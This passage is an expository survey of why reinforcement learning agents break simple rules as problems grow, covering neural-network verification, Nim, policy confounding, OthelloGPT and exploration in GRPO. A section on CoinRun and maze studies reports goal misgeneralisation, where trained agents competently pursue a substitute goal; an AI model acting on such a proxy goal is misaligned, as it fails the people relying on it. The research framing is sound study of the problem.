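For example, suppose a tiny neural network controls how fast a computer sends data. Its input x is a score for network conditions, from 0 for good to 2 for excellent, and its output y is the change in the sending rate. It has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1), and y = h₁ − h₂. The rule is that y must never be negative.

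The solver can start by finding the range of each unit separately. h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. This range includes negative numbers, so it does not prove the rule, even though no input produces a negative y. The solver therefore splits the problem at the point where h₂ switches on. If x is at most 1, then h₂ = 0 and y = x, which is never negative. If x is greater than 1, then h₂ = x − 1 and y = 1. The rule holds in both cases, so it holds for every input between 0 and 2.

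Researchers have applied this kind of analysis to Aurora, a real controller for internet traffic. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) trained it in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* to adjust how fast a source sends data so that it uses the network's capacity efficiently. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states several rules for Aurora. One is that it should not reduce its sending rate when recent delays have been low and no data has recently been lost. The solver looks for an input that meets these conditions and makes Aurora cut its rate by a given amount b or more. If no such input exists, Aurora never makes a cut that large under those conditions, though it might still make smaller ones.

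The same work distinguishes rules about a single decision from rules about what must eventually happen. For example, Aurora should eventually increase its rate if excellent conditions continue. A controller that never reduced or raised its rate would satisfy the single-decision rule but still waste most of the network's capacity.

Verification becomes harder as networks grow, because every hidden unit that can be on or off may double the number of cases. A network with 600 such units, the number of hidden units in Raghu and colleagues' main defenders, has up to 2^600 combinations. Solvers rule out large groups of combinations together, so the limit depends on the network, the rule and the size of the region rather than on a fixed number of units. A solver can also run out of time without an answer. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) compares three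 solvers on learned controllers for computer networks and finds that each is better at different problems. Using only one would have left a considerable share of questions unresolved.

If a solver finds a violation, the designer still has to fix the controller, and a newly trained one may also fail. *Canopy* (2024) therefore combines verification with training to produce both a controller and a certificate that the controller satisfies the chosen rules.

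A proof applies only to the rule and region that the tester wrote down, so it doesn't cover any cases that the definition of excellent conditions leaves out. A proof about a network also doesn't cover a search built around it, as in Leela or KataGo, because the final move then depends on many network outputs. Any violation the solver returns is a real violation by the network, but the input may never arise in practice, just as no defender has to decide about a piece that has already reached the top.

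In the attacker–defender game, a tester can check a small board without a solver. With K = 5, there are 376,991 different groups of up to 31 pieces below the top level. A program could pair each group with an empty set, in both orders, and check the defender's choice each time, which would prove or refute the empty-set rule for all of these groups. With K = 20 and the same limit on pieces, there are about 78 trillion groups. A solver might still settle the question, but the tester would have to restrict it to whole numbers of pieces, or it could return a violation that involves a fraction of a piece.

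## How violations grow with the size of the problem

Trained defenders in the attacker–defender game broke the empty-set rule more often on taller boards. Interpreting such a trend requires knowing what the researchers counted and what they held constant as the problem grew.

### What can grow

One measure is the violation rate on a fixed set of test situations. The empty-set plot by Raghu and colleagues shows this rate because it covers every possible lone piece, including those a defender never has to judge in a game.

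A tester can instead count violations only in the situations an agent meets while playing. Against an optimal attacker, a defender faces an empty set only when one piece remains, and in a close game that piece is usually near the top. A defender could therefore fail the test at every level in the bottom half of the board but rarely meet any of those pairs in play. Raghu and colleagues counted other mistakes during play, including the fatal ones that throw away a winnable game, and plotted them against K, but they did not do this for violations of the empty-set rule.

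Someone who relies on an agent may care more about the chance of at least one violation in an episode than about the chance of one at each decision. If the agent makes n decisions and has an independent probability e of breaking the rule at each, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − e)^n. With e = 1%, it is 9.6% for 10 decisions and 63% for 100. Longer episodes are therefore more likely to contain a violation even if the agent is no worse at any single decision.

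The formula assumes that violations are independent of one another. If every decision in one episode out of 100 is a violation and the other episodes contain none, e is 1%, but so is the chance that an episode contains a violation, however long the episodes are. If e is 1% and no episode contains more than one violation, that chance is 10% for episodes of 10 decisions and 100% for episodes of 100. The formula fits the empty-set rule badly because a defender that destroys the last piece ends the game. Against an optimal attacker, the defender therefore gets a second chance to break the rule only if it broke the rule the first time.

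The effect of size also depends on whether the problem grows in training or in testing. Raghu and colleagues trained some defenders on tall boards and tested them on shorter ones. The defenders did worse as the difference in height increased. A short board is equivalent to a tall board with empty lower levels, so a perfect strategy for the tall board would also win every winnable game on the short one. The researchers did not try the reverse, because a defender trained on a short board cannot learn how to weight the levels that only a taller board has.

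### A model of errors in the weights

Small errors in what a defender learns could produce more empty-set violations on taller boards. The following model is a made-up illustration, not a finding by Raghu and colleagues.

Suppose a linear defender learns how much a piece at each level adds to the potential, with an error of about ±0.01 in each weight. Where the true weight is well above 0.01, the learned weight is still positive, and the defender destroys a lone piece at that level. Below 0.01, the error can make the learned weight negative, so the defender's choice is roughly random. The true weight is 1/64 (about 0.016) for a piece six levels below the top and 1/128 (about 0.008) for one seven levels below.

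No level is that far down when K = 5, but 4 of the 11 levels are when K = 10, and 14 of the 21 are when K = 20. If the defender fails at half of these levels on average, its violation rate rises from zero to 18% and then 33%. The sharp cutoff at 0.01 makes little difference. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, the rates are close to 0%, 14% and 31%.

Another possible cause is that most violations don't reduce the agent's reward. The last column of the table gives the rates for a defender that chooses correctly one level below the top and at random everywhere else.

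| K | Levels with a weight below 0.01 | Violation rate from weight errors | Violation rate from random costless choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 6 | 0% | 42% |
| 10 | 4 of 11 | 18% | 45% |
| 20 | 14 of 21 | 33% | 48% |

A steep rise from near zero would favour weight errors, but both causes could affect a real defender. Recording failures by level, over many training runs, would separate the two causes better. For example, a piece three levels below the top has a weight of 1/8. Almost every defender should destroy it if weight errors are the cause, but about half should spare it if defenders choose at random whenever a violation is costless.

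Neither cause makes the defender lose games to lone pieces, because it still destroys a spared piece before the piece reaches the top.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the error is the same size at every level. If each weight were off by 1% of its own value, no weight would change sign and the defender would never break the rule. Training may also correct the weights for low levels if the boards contain many pieces at those levels. With K = 20, 64 pieces at level 13 have a potential of 0.5. A defender with a negative weight for that level might spare all of them and give a perfect attacker a winning position. If such positions are common in training, it strongly rewards the defender for getting that weight right.

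### Nim and its winning rule

The evidence that errors grow with problem size is more detailed for Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained agents to play with five, six and seven heaps. As in the attacker–defender game, a short calculation identifies the best moves in every position, so they could mark the agents' choices as right or wrong.

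The calculation uses the nim-sum. To find it, write the size of each heap in binary, then write 1 under every column with an odd number of 1s and 0 under every other column. If the result is all zeros, the player to move will lose against good play. Otherwise, at least one move makes the nim-sum zero, and a player who makes such a move every turn wins. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the calculation is:

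| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nim-sum is not zero, so the player to move can win. The two heaps of 5 cancel out, and the heaps of 1 and 3 together have a nim-sum of 2. The player therefore has to take seven counters from the heap of 9, leaving 2, because every other move loses against good play.

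### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion achieves the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position. An expert makes a best move in every position that legal play can reach.

They illustrate the difference with a board that has one heap of 2 and many heaps of 1. If there are 100 heaps of 1, the first player wins by removing the heap of 2. Every later move has to remove one heap of 1, so neither player can make a mistake and the first player takes the last counter. A champion therefore has to know only the opening move, while an expert also has to play well whenever the heap of 2 remains, however many heaps of 1 are left. The expert should take both counters from the heap of 2 if the number of heaps of 1 is even, and one counter from it if the number is odd.

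A champion can therefore break a sound rule in many positions and never lose, as long as its own play avoids those positions. The agent that always takes one stone in the stone game is similar, although a true champion would have to beat every opponent.

### Accuracy with five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis built their agents in the style of AlphaZero, with a search guided by a network that proposed moves and predicted the winner. The network had a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which reads its input one item at a time and carries information forward. The five-heap game began with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added heaps of 11 and 13. Before each move, the search ran 50 simulations for five heaps, 60 for six and 100 for seven.

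The researchers tracked the agents' progress by rating them against their own earlier versions. The rating rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. A higher rating means that an agent plays better than its earlier versions, but the agent can still lose to a perfect opponent.

To judge the network's expertise, they checked how often its preferred move was a winning move and how often it correctly predicted whether the player to move could win. They tested the predictions on every position with five heaps, and on 10,000 randomly chosen positions with six and with seven heaps.

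| Heaps | Possible positions | Preferred move | Correct predictions of the winner | Accuracy of always predicting a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | Much better than random | About 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Smaller advantage | Above 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | Close to random | Near 50% | 93.6% |

The last column follows from the rules of Nim and does not appear in the study. For any sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one size of the fifth makes the nim-sum zero, and the fifth heap can always have that size. The first four heaps have 384 possible combinations, so 384 of the 3,840 positions are losing for the player to move. A network that always predicted a win would be right 90% of the time without learning anything about the nim-sum.

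Zhou and Riis treat 50% as chance, which would be correct if the test gave equal weight to winning and losing positions, but they do not describe any such weighting. Without it, the 90% score with five heaps is weak evidence that the network could tell winning positions from losing ones, and the networks for six and seven heaps did worse than if they had always given the same answer. Part of the reason may be that the test positions differ from those in training. When both players play well, the player to move is winning in about half the positions of a game. Separate accuracies for winning and losing positions would show how much each network had learned.

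The quality of the preferred moves is therefore better evidence of a decline. The cause is harder to identify because several things changed together. The number of positions grew 168-fold from five heaps to seven, games became longer, and the nim-sum depended on more heaps, while the LSTM layer stayed the same size.

### A winning move that search missed

The agents' play in single positions shows the difference between a champion and an expert. In the starting position with five heaps, the network gave 97.9% probability to the winning move, which removes the heap of 9. But if the first player takes two counters from the heap of 7 instead, the second player faces the position in the worked example, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. In that position, the network gave 97.4% probability to a losing move, taking eight counters from the heap of 9. The winning move is to take seven from that heap,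 which the search had still not found after more than four million simulations.

Zhou and Riis attribute this failure to the network's confidence in the wrong move, which directed the search away from the right one. Their reported percentages imply that the search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million. This suggests that the network's evaluation of the position after the winning move was also wrong. If the network had rated that position as good for the player who made the move, the search would have returned to it, because all the moves the search favoured looked bad.

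The failure occurs one move from the start of the game, but the agent may rarely have seen this position in training. Once it had learned to open by removing the heap of 9, it would seldom have played the other opening in self-play. A test limited to positions the agent usually reaches could therefore miss this error.

More search helped in one of the six-heap positions, with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10. The network's four preferred moves all lost, but the search gave the only winning move 53.7% of its visits after 65,536 simulations and 99.1% after 4.2 million. From the start of the seven-heap game, the search did not clearly prefer any of the three moves that Zhou and Riis list as winning, even after 4.2 million simulations. One of these is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, but the nim-sum shows that the winning move in that heap is to take three. The other two are correct.

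### Two controls

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find out whether the neural network was the problem. In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables that stored a separate policy and value for every position with five heaps. The tables reached about 80% accuracy. Compared with the network, the table for choosing moves was about twice as accurate, and the table for predicting the winner was about equally accurate.

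A table can store the right answer for each position whatever the underlying rule. The table chose moves better than the network did, which suggests that the network struggled to represent or learn the rule. But the table still had wrong answers for a fifth of the positions, so the network cannot be the cause of every error. The researchers tried tables only with five heaps, so these results do not explain the decline from five heaps to seven. A table holds no learned answers for positions the agent has not visited, and with seven heaps it would need 168 times as many entries.

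In the second control, one player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. A player lost when they had no counters left to take. The best strategy in this game is to take one counter at a time, to have as many turns as possible. Agents with the same network and the same way of representing the board learned it within ten rounds of training.

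Zhou and Riis conclude that ordinary Nim was difficult because of the nim-sum. But the variant is also easier because taking one counter from any of your own heaps is always a best move, so an agent hardly has to look at the board, while in ordinary Nim it has to consider every heap. A closer control would use a game whose best move also depends on every heap, but through a weighted total instead of a nim-sum.

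The researchers also acknowledge that they did not search widely for better training settings. They say they aimed to diagnose the difficulty, not to prove that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim. The order of the heaps doesn't matter in Nim, but an LSTM processes them in order, so a network that ignores order might learn more efficiently. They left newer versions of AlphaZero for future work. Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works, said in a statement that the results do not diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

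### Why the nim-sum is hard to learn

Each digit of the nim-sum depends on parity, meaning whether the number of 1s in its column is odd or even, so changing any one entry changes the digit. If one entry is hidden and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the others give no information about the answer. A network that has learned part of the rule therefore gets little benefit from it. In chess or Go, by contrast, seeing part of the board usually helps a player judge who is ahead.

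Self-play can make the problem worse because the agent learns from its own results. A mistake later in the game can turn a winning position into a loss, so training marks the earlier position as bad. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) illustrates how such noise accumulates. If each of L steps independently reverses the final result with probability ε, the result is correct with probability (1 + (1 − 2ε)^L)/2. With ε = 1% and 50 steps, this is about 68%. The probability of at least one reversal is 39%, but an even number of reversals leaves the result correct. Riis notes that real mistakes need not follow this model, because a bad move does not always change the winner.

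Riis also trained networks without self-play, on a million positions with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters and the correct moves for each. A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move in about 8% of test positions. Noisy results cannot explain this failure, because the training labels were all correct.

Another network of the same design, which also saw the previous position, reached about 99.99%. Seeing the previous position makes the task much easier because in this experiment it always had a nim-sum of zero, so the new nim-sum depends only on the heap that changed. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 have a nim-sum of zero. If the opponent reduces the 5 (0101) to 4 (0100), the new nim-sum is 1. The player can restore zero by making a matching change in another heap, here by reducing the 3 to 2.

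Even this network learned in stages. After 23 passes through the training data, it was correct about 54% of the time, and nearly all its errors were in the last binary digit of the change it had to make. It later learned that digit too. These results come from one training run with each kind of input.

Once a player has made the nim-sum zero, they can keep restoring it this way and win. The method does not find the first winning move from an arbitrary position, so it is not enough on its own to produce a full champion or an expert. Riis also leaves open whether an agent could discover the method by self-play.

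The same paper proves that a restricted class of networks cannot choose winning moves on boards of every size when they see only the current position. Networks in this class have a fixed number of layers, and their weights come from a fixed, limited set. Ordinary networks, including the ones Riis trained, do not belong to it. In the first version, *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (2024), Riis presented the theory as resolving a controversy over the Nim results. The newer version makes a narrower claim and leaves the causes of failure in ordinary training to further experiments.

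A network can represent the rule, at least on small boards. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), a language model wrote every weight of a network for three-heap Nim without using training data, and the network chose correctly in all 512 positions. Zhou and Riis used an LSTM because it can represent parity in principle, so their results suggest that the difficulty lies in learning the rule rather than representing it.

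### Why the two games may fail for different reasons

Accuracy fell with size in both Nim and the empty-set test, although the agents had to learn very different rules. A defender obeys the empty-set rule if it gives every piece a positive weight, and even perfect defence needs only a weighted sum. Each correct weight by itself helps the defender compare many pairs of sets. In Nim, however, knowing all but one entry in a column can be no better than knowing none.

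In Nim, any wrong move from a winning position gives a perfect opponent a forced win, but a defender in the attacker–defender game can often spare a low piece and destroy it later. Such harmless violations could explain much of the growth in empty-set failures, but not the wrong moves in winning Nim positions.

Supervised learning also had different results in the two games. In the attacker–defender game, a supervised network trained on correct moves chose correctly more often than the reinforcement learning agent. In Nim, Riis's network that saw only the current position was also trained on correct moves, but it failed almost completely. The Nim results are therefore poor evidence that parity, or anything equally hard to learn, caused the empty-set violations.

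### Rules that carry over to larger problems

A policy can stay accurate as problems grow if its rules do not mention size. Bonet and Geffner (2025) tested this in *Learning General Policies From Examples*. They worked on planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Their method learns short symbolic rules from plans that another program found.

One of the tasks is to clear everything off a chosen block. Let n be the number of blocks above it. The policy has two rules:

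- If the gripper is empty and n is above zero, pick up a block so that n falls.
- If the gripper is holding a block, put it down without changing n.

These rules work for any number of blocks. Each time the gripper picks up a block, n falls, and it never rises, so the policy must eventually stop. The learning method accepts only sets of rules whose structure guarantees that they eventually stop. The rules must also reach the goal in the training problems.

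On the harder task of rearranging blocks into a given set of stacks, Bonet and Geffner trained a policy on problems with 10 blocks and tested it on 30 problems with 20 to 45 blocks. It solved all 30 with some help from search. Across 14 kinds of task, including this one, the learned policies were tested on larger problems and solved all of them in 13 tasks and 41.7% in the other, which involved preparing and serving snacks. They also needed limited search on some problems in the snack task and two sliding-tile tasks, but solved every problem in the other ten tasks without search.

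These tests cover only tasks for which the method had found a policy. It found none for 14 of the 34 kinds of task the researchers tried. In three cases the program ran out of time, and in the other eleven the available state descriptions could not express a distinction the policy needed.

The comparison with the defenders is not controlled. Bonet and Geffner's policies learn from working plans, while a defender learns from wins and losses against an opponent. The policies also start with a language for describing and counting objects, in which "if one set has no pieces, destroy the other" is the same rule at K = 5 and K = 20. A defender's network has separate inputs for every level, so on a taller board it has to learn how to treat a lone piece at each added level.

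A symbolic form would help more with some games than with others. The conditions in Bonet and Geffner's rules can check whether a count is zero or positive, which is enough for the empty-set rule. They cannot directly check whether a count is odd or even, so the nim-sum would need a richer language.

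## Why training leaves simple rules unlearned

The defenders' networks were large enough to represent perfect defence, so their empty-set violations must come from training. Researchers working on other tasks have described several ways training can leave a simple rule unlearned, and each leads to predictions that an experiment could contradict.

### Situations that never come up

Training corrects a network only on the situations it encounters, so the network may not learn a rule if the cases the rule covers hardly ever arise. Raghu and colleagues did not calculate which lone pieces their defenders could meet, but much of the answer follows from the rules of the game and the attackers' procedures.

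On a board with K = 20 and a starting potential of 0.95, the disjoint support attacker never makes the defender choose between a lone piece at level 2 and an empty set, as long as the attacker can meet its chosen shares. This attacker gives the smaller set at least 10% of the potential. If the defender destroys the larger set, the potential of the smaller one doubles, so at least a fifth of the total remains. Destroying the smaller set by mistake leaves more. A piece at level 2 can have survived at most two turns, because every survivor climbs a level each turn. After two turns, the potential on the board is still at least 0.95 × 0.2² = 0.038, about 10,000 times the 2^−18 potential of a lone piece at level 2.

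In general, a lone piece at level l cannot be reached if 10^l is less than 0.95 × 2^K. At K = 20, this rules out levels 0 to 5. Level 6 is barely possible. It requires the attacker to pick 10%, one of its four possible shares, six times in a row, which happens at most once in 4,096 games. The table also includes the piece at level K, which no defender has to judge.

| K | Levels out of reach for a lone piece | Test pairs never met | Share of the test |
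|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 and 1 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 to 2 | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| 20 | 0 to 5 | 7 of 21 | 33% |

Against this attacker, the share of test positions the defender never met in training shrinks as the board grows, so it can't explain why violations became more common. The optimal attacker instead splits the pieces evenly, which keeps the potential high until few pieces are left, and a lone piece then usually appears just below the top. If a defender met lone pieces only one or two levels below the top, the unmet share would rise from 67% at K = 5 to 90% at K = 20.

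One exception is a game with K = 20 that starts with one piece on each of levels 16 to 19 and one at level 0, for a potential of about 0.94. The most even split puts the highest piece in one set and the rest in the other. A perfect defender destroys the highest piece on each of the first four turns, which leaves only the piece that started at level 0, now at level 4. How often this happened in training depends on how the program drew its starting positions.

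Raghu and colleagues found evidence that the range of positions matters in this game. Defenders trained against the optimal attacker did worse against the disjoint support attacker, so the researchers tried training the attacker as well, using a network that chose where to cut the board. Over eight seeds, defenders trained this way did noticeably better against the disjoint support attacker, which they had not faced in training, than defenders trained against the optimal attacker.

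With K = 15, the learning attacker lost from a potential of 1.1, where it could have forced a win. Its bad splits presumably gave the defender practice with lopsided choices, though Raghu and colleagues did not measure this. They also found that defenders trained on a narrow range of similar starting positions did significantly worse from other starts. They report no separate empty-set test for any of these defenders, so the results show that coverage affects play in general, but not whether it caused the violations.

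Lack of experience would be a poor explanation if a defender broke the rule just as often for lone pieces it had met thousands of times. The explanation would also be weaker if adding low lone pieces to the starting positions didn't change how often the defender broke the rule, provided the reward gave it some reason to destroy those pieces promptly.

### Regularities that come from the agent's own habits

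An agent can also stop encountering situations that were common early in training. As its policy settles, it repeats the same few routes through the task, and anything that happens to occur along those routes can seem like a reliable guide. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding.

The main example is a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent gets a reward of +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. It can remember the signal, but once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it no longer needs to, because it can tell from its location which signal it saw. Forgetting the signal then doesn't lower its reward unless something pushes it onto the other path.

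The formal definition uses a state representation Φ, which keeps some of the variables that describe a state s and drops the rest. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and some action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if there is a similar mismatch in the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward for action a in the states with these values that the policy actually visits. The right side covers all states with these values, visited or not. The do-operator comes from the mathematics of causation and means setting the variables by hand instead of letting the policy produce them. In the maze, suppose Φ keeps only the agent's location. At the green goal, the left side is +1, because an agent with a settled policy only goes there after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1, because somebody could have put the agent there after a purple one.

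To test whether this happens, Suau and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary maze and regularly evaluated them in a version with ice in the middle that made them slip from one path to the other. With PPO, the return in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents committed to their preferred paths. DQN agents kept performing optimally in both mazes. DQN learns from a store of past experiences, so older policies continue to influence its training. When they cut the store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN's performance on ice declined too. PPO's decline disappeared when a random action replaced the agent's choice 20% of the time.

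The agents learned to handle the detour and then lost the ability, which distinguishes policy confounding from a simple lack of experience. If an agent fails from the beginning, or still fails when trained on a broad mixture of old and new experience, its own habits are an unlikely cause. Failure to improve when random actions are added is weaker evidence against habits as the cause, because in another task, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door, random actions were not enough to remove the habit.

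Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that part of the problem depends on how the algorithm weights its experience. Some algorithms reinforce an action according to its value Q, and others according to its advantage, which is how much better it did than expected. Suau shows that the advantage equals

(1 − p) × (Q − Q̃).

Here p is how often this state and action occur among all those that look the same under Φ, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. Rare experiences count for more, since a pair that makes up 1% of the agent's experience has a weight of 0.99, while one that makes up 99% has a weight of 0.01. In three simple environments, agents trained with plain values failed when they left their usual routes, but agents trained with advantages coped. PPO normally uses advantages too, yet it produced the bad habits in the icy maze. Suau reports that batch size and how a program rescales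 advantages can change the result considerably, which may account for the difference.

### A different rule that fits the training

Even without such habits, the training situations can fail to show which rule the agent should learn. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward.

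When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it and went to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal, and so earns little reward. An agent that got stuck or fell into a pit would instead have shown a lack of competence.

"Go to the end" is a loose description, since an agent that moves right and one that looks for the final wall would behave alike in every training level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by making the wall permeable. The agents reached it 114 times and continued through it every time. But the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates, so the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

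The agents went for the coin much more reliably when the researchers put it in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. That variation was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere in a level.

The 2% figure does not apply to every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and its substitute required different behaviour. In two of the games, the agents kept following the substitute until such levels made up about 10% of training. In the third, they stopped following it at about 1%.

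They also prove that training can end with the wrong rule if the two goals can be distinguished in only a few levels. Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the goals can be distinguished in a share α of the levels. An agent that follows the substitute goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop with this agent. Whether it does depends on which rule the network learns more easily.

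Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to correct this by training on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and the best policy's. A program searched for such levels and replayed them. In the game where a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner, all versions of the method worked when only 1% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The method would not help with a defender that breaks the empty-set rule in games it wins anyway, because the best policy can do no better than win and the regret is therefore zero.

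In the attacker–defender game, a defender can do just as well as the perfect strategy by destroying A whenever A has a potential of at least 0.5 and destroying B otherwise, without ever looking at B. If the total potential is below 1 and A has at least 0.5, B has less than 0.5, so sparing B leaves a total below 1 after its pieces climb. If A has less than 0.5, sparing A is safe for the same reason. The defender can therefore win every winnable game against any attacker, and a linear network with a constant term could represent its strategy with half the usual inputs.

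This defender often breaks the empty-set rule. If A holds a single piece that is more than one level below the top and B is empty, A's potential is below 0.5, so the defender destroys the empty set. It fails on 4 of 6 pairs at K = 5 and 19 of 21 at K = 20 when the piece is in A, but never when the piece is in B. No amount of training on wins and losses would correct this, because the defender already wins whenever a win is possible.

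This one-sided rule is an invented example. The defenders in the experiment can't have learned exactly this rule, because it would also have beaten the disjoint support attacker every time. A real network might still have learned to rely on one set more than the other, and repeating the test with the piece on each side would show whether it had. If the defenders failed equally often on both sides, a one-sided rule would not be the explanation, although some other substitute might be.

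### Many local rules in place of one

A network may also learn a rule in pieces, handling each kind of case separately, so it gets some right and others wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from OthelloGPT, a network that predicts the next move in the board game Othello from the moves so far. It learned from random legal games without reward, so it is not a reinforcement learning agent. It shows what a network can learn in place of a compact rule, but not how often reinforcement learning has the same result.

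In Othello, a player must put a disc on an empty square so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A programmer would write this rule once and apply it to every square and direction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that handles a much narrower case. If a disc has just been placed on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This condition applies only to those particular squares, so it doesn't cover the same pattern one row lower.

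To see how common such neurons were, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron, using a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In the layer they examined most closely, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The remaining neurons probably do something less local, or follow conditions that take more than four questions to check.

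They also tested whether the neurons affect the network's predictions. For each square, they chose a pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons that respond to it. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore partly affect the predictions, but the network usually still gave the move a substantial probability, so other parts of it must contribute.

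OthelloGPT's top predictions are legal more than 99% of the time. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58. A collection of local rules could produce this pattern if late positions contain more combinations that the rules handle badly, but Cao and colleagues did not test that explanation.

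The choice of training games also affects what the network learns. Cao and colleagues summarise earlier work on a version trained on championship games, whose players avoid most legal moves. This version sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it then produced mostly invalid games.

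Finding local detectors doesn't prove that a network lacks the general rule. OthelloGPT has to judge all the squares at once, in eight layers, and even a hand-built network for the task would need many separate checks. But a network that learned its checks piecemeal should fail on some patterns that were rare in training, while a complete set of checks would cover them.

A defender could learn the empty-set rule as 2(K + 1) separate facts, one for each level in each set. A taller board adds more facts, but they would raise the violation rate only if they were harder to learn than the others. If failures were unrelated to how often each lone piece appeared in training, gaps in the training examples could not explain them.

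### Actions that rarely get a chance to succeed

Reinforcement learning strengthens an action after it has led to reward, so it can't strengthen the right action if the agent never tries it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much success this kind of training needs. They built small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly how often each model would try the right action before reinforcement learning began.

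The models played text puzzles. In a typical one, a locked chest blocks the way, and a key and a hammer lie next to it. The key normally works 80% of the time. In 5% of the puzzles, something has changed, and only the hammer works. A failed attempt always produces the same message, so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed puzzle. If v is the initial probability of a change, the probability after k failures with the key is

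v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k).

With v = 5%, the probability rises to 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last attempt, switching is better once the probability exceeds about 44%, so the player should switch after two failures.

Each model first learned to imitate 9 million games by a scripted player, and the researchers controlled how often that player switched in time. They then trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model makes a group of attempts at each puzzle and each attempt is compared with the group's average. If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, the group has no effect on the model.

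When the scripted games showed a switch from the key to the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 models trained in small groups learned to switch. When the games showed it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 models learned it. Training even cut the small probability these models had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards. Of 210 runs, 138 learned none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned all nine, and only 19 learned some but not all.

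What predicted success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. If q is the probability that a single attempt does this on a given puzzle, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number, D. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted the following law to 400 runs:

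P(the model learns to switch) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D)).

The chance is about 10% for D = 10, 50% for D = 35 and 90% for D = 80.

This explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when the attempts were in groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did when they were in groups of 256. The larger groups cover only 400 puzzles, and the hammer works in about 20 of them, so D cannot be much above 20 however often the model tries the hammer. Showing the same 400 puzzles eight times each raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 10 out of 10.

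The law also predicted that 15.1 of 20 runs would learn the rarer switch, at 1 in 232, when given four or eight times as much training, and 15 did.

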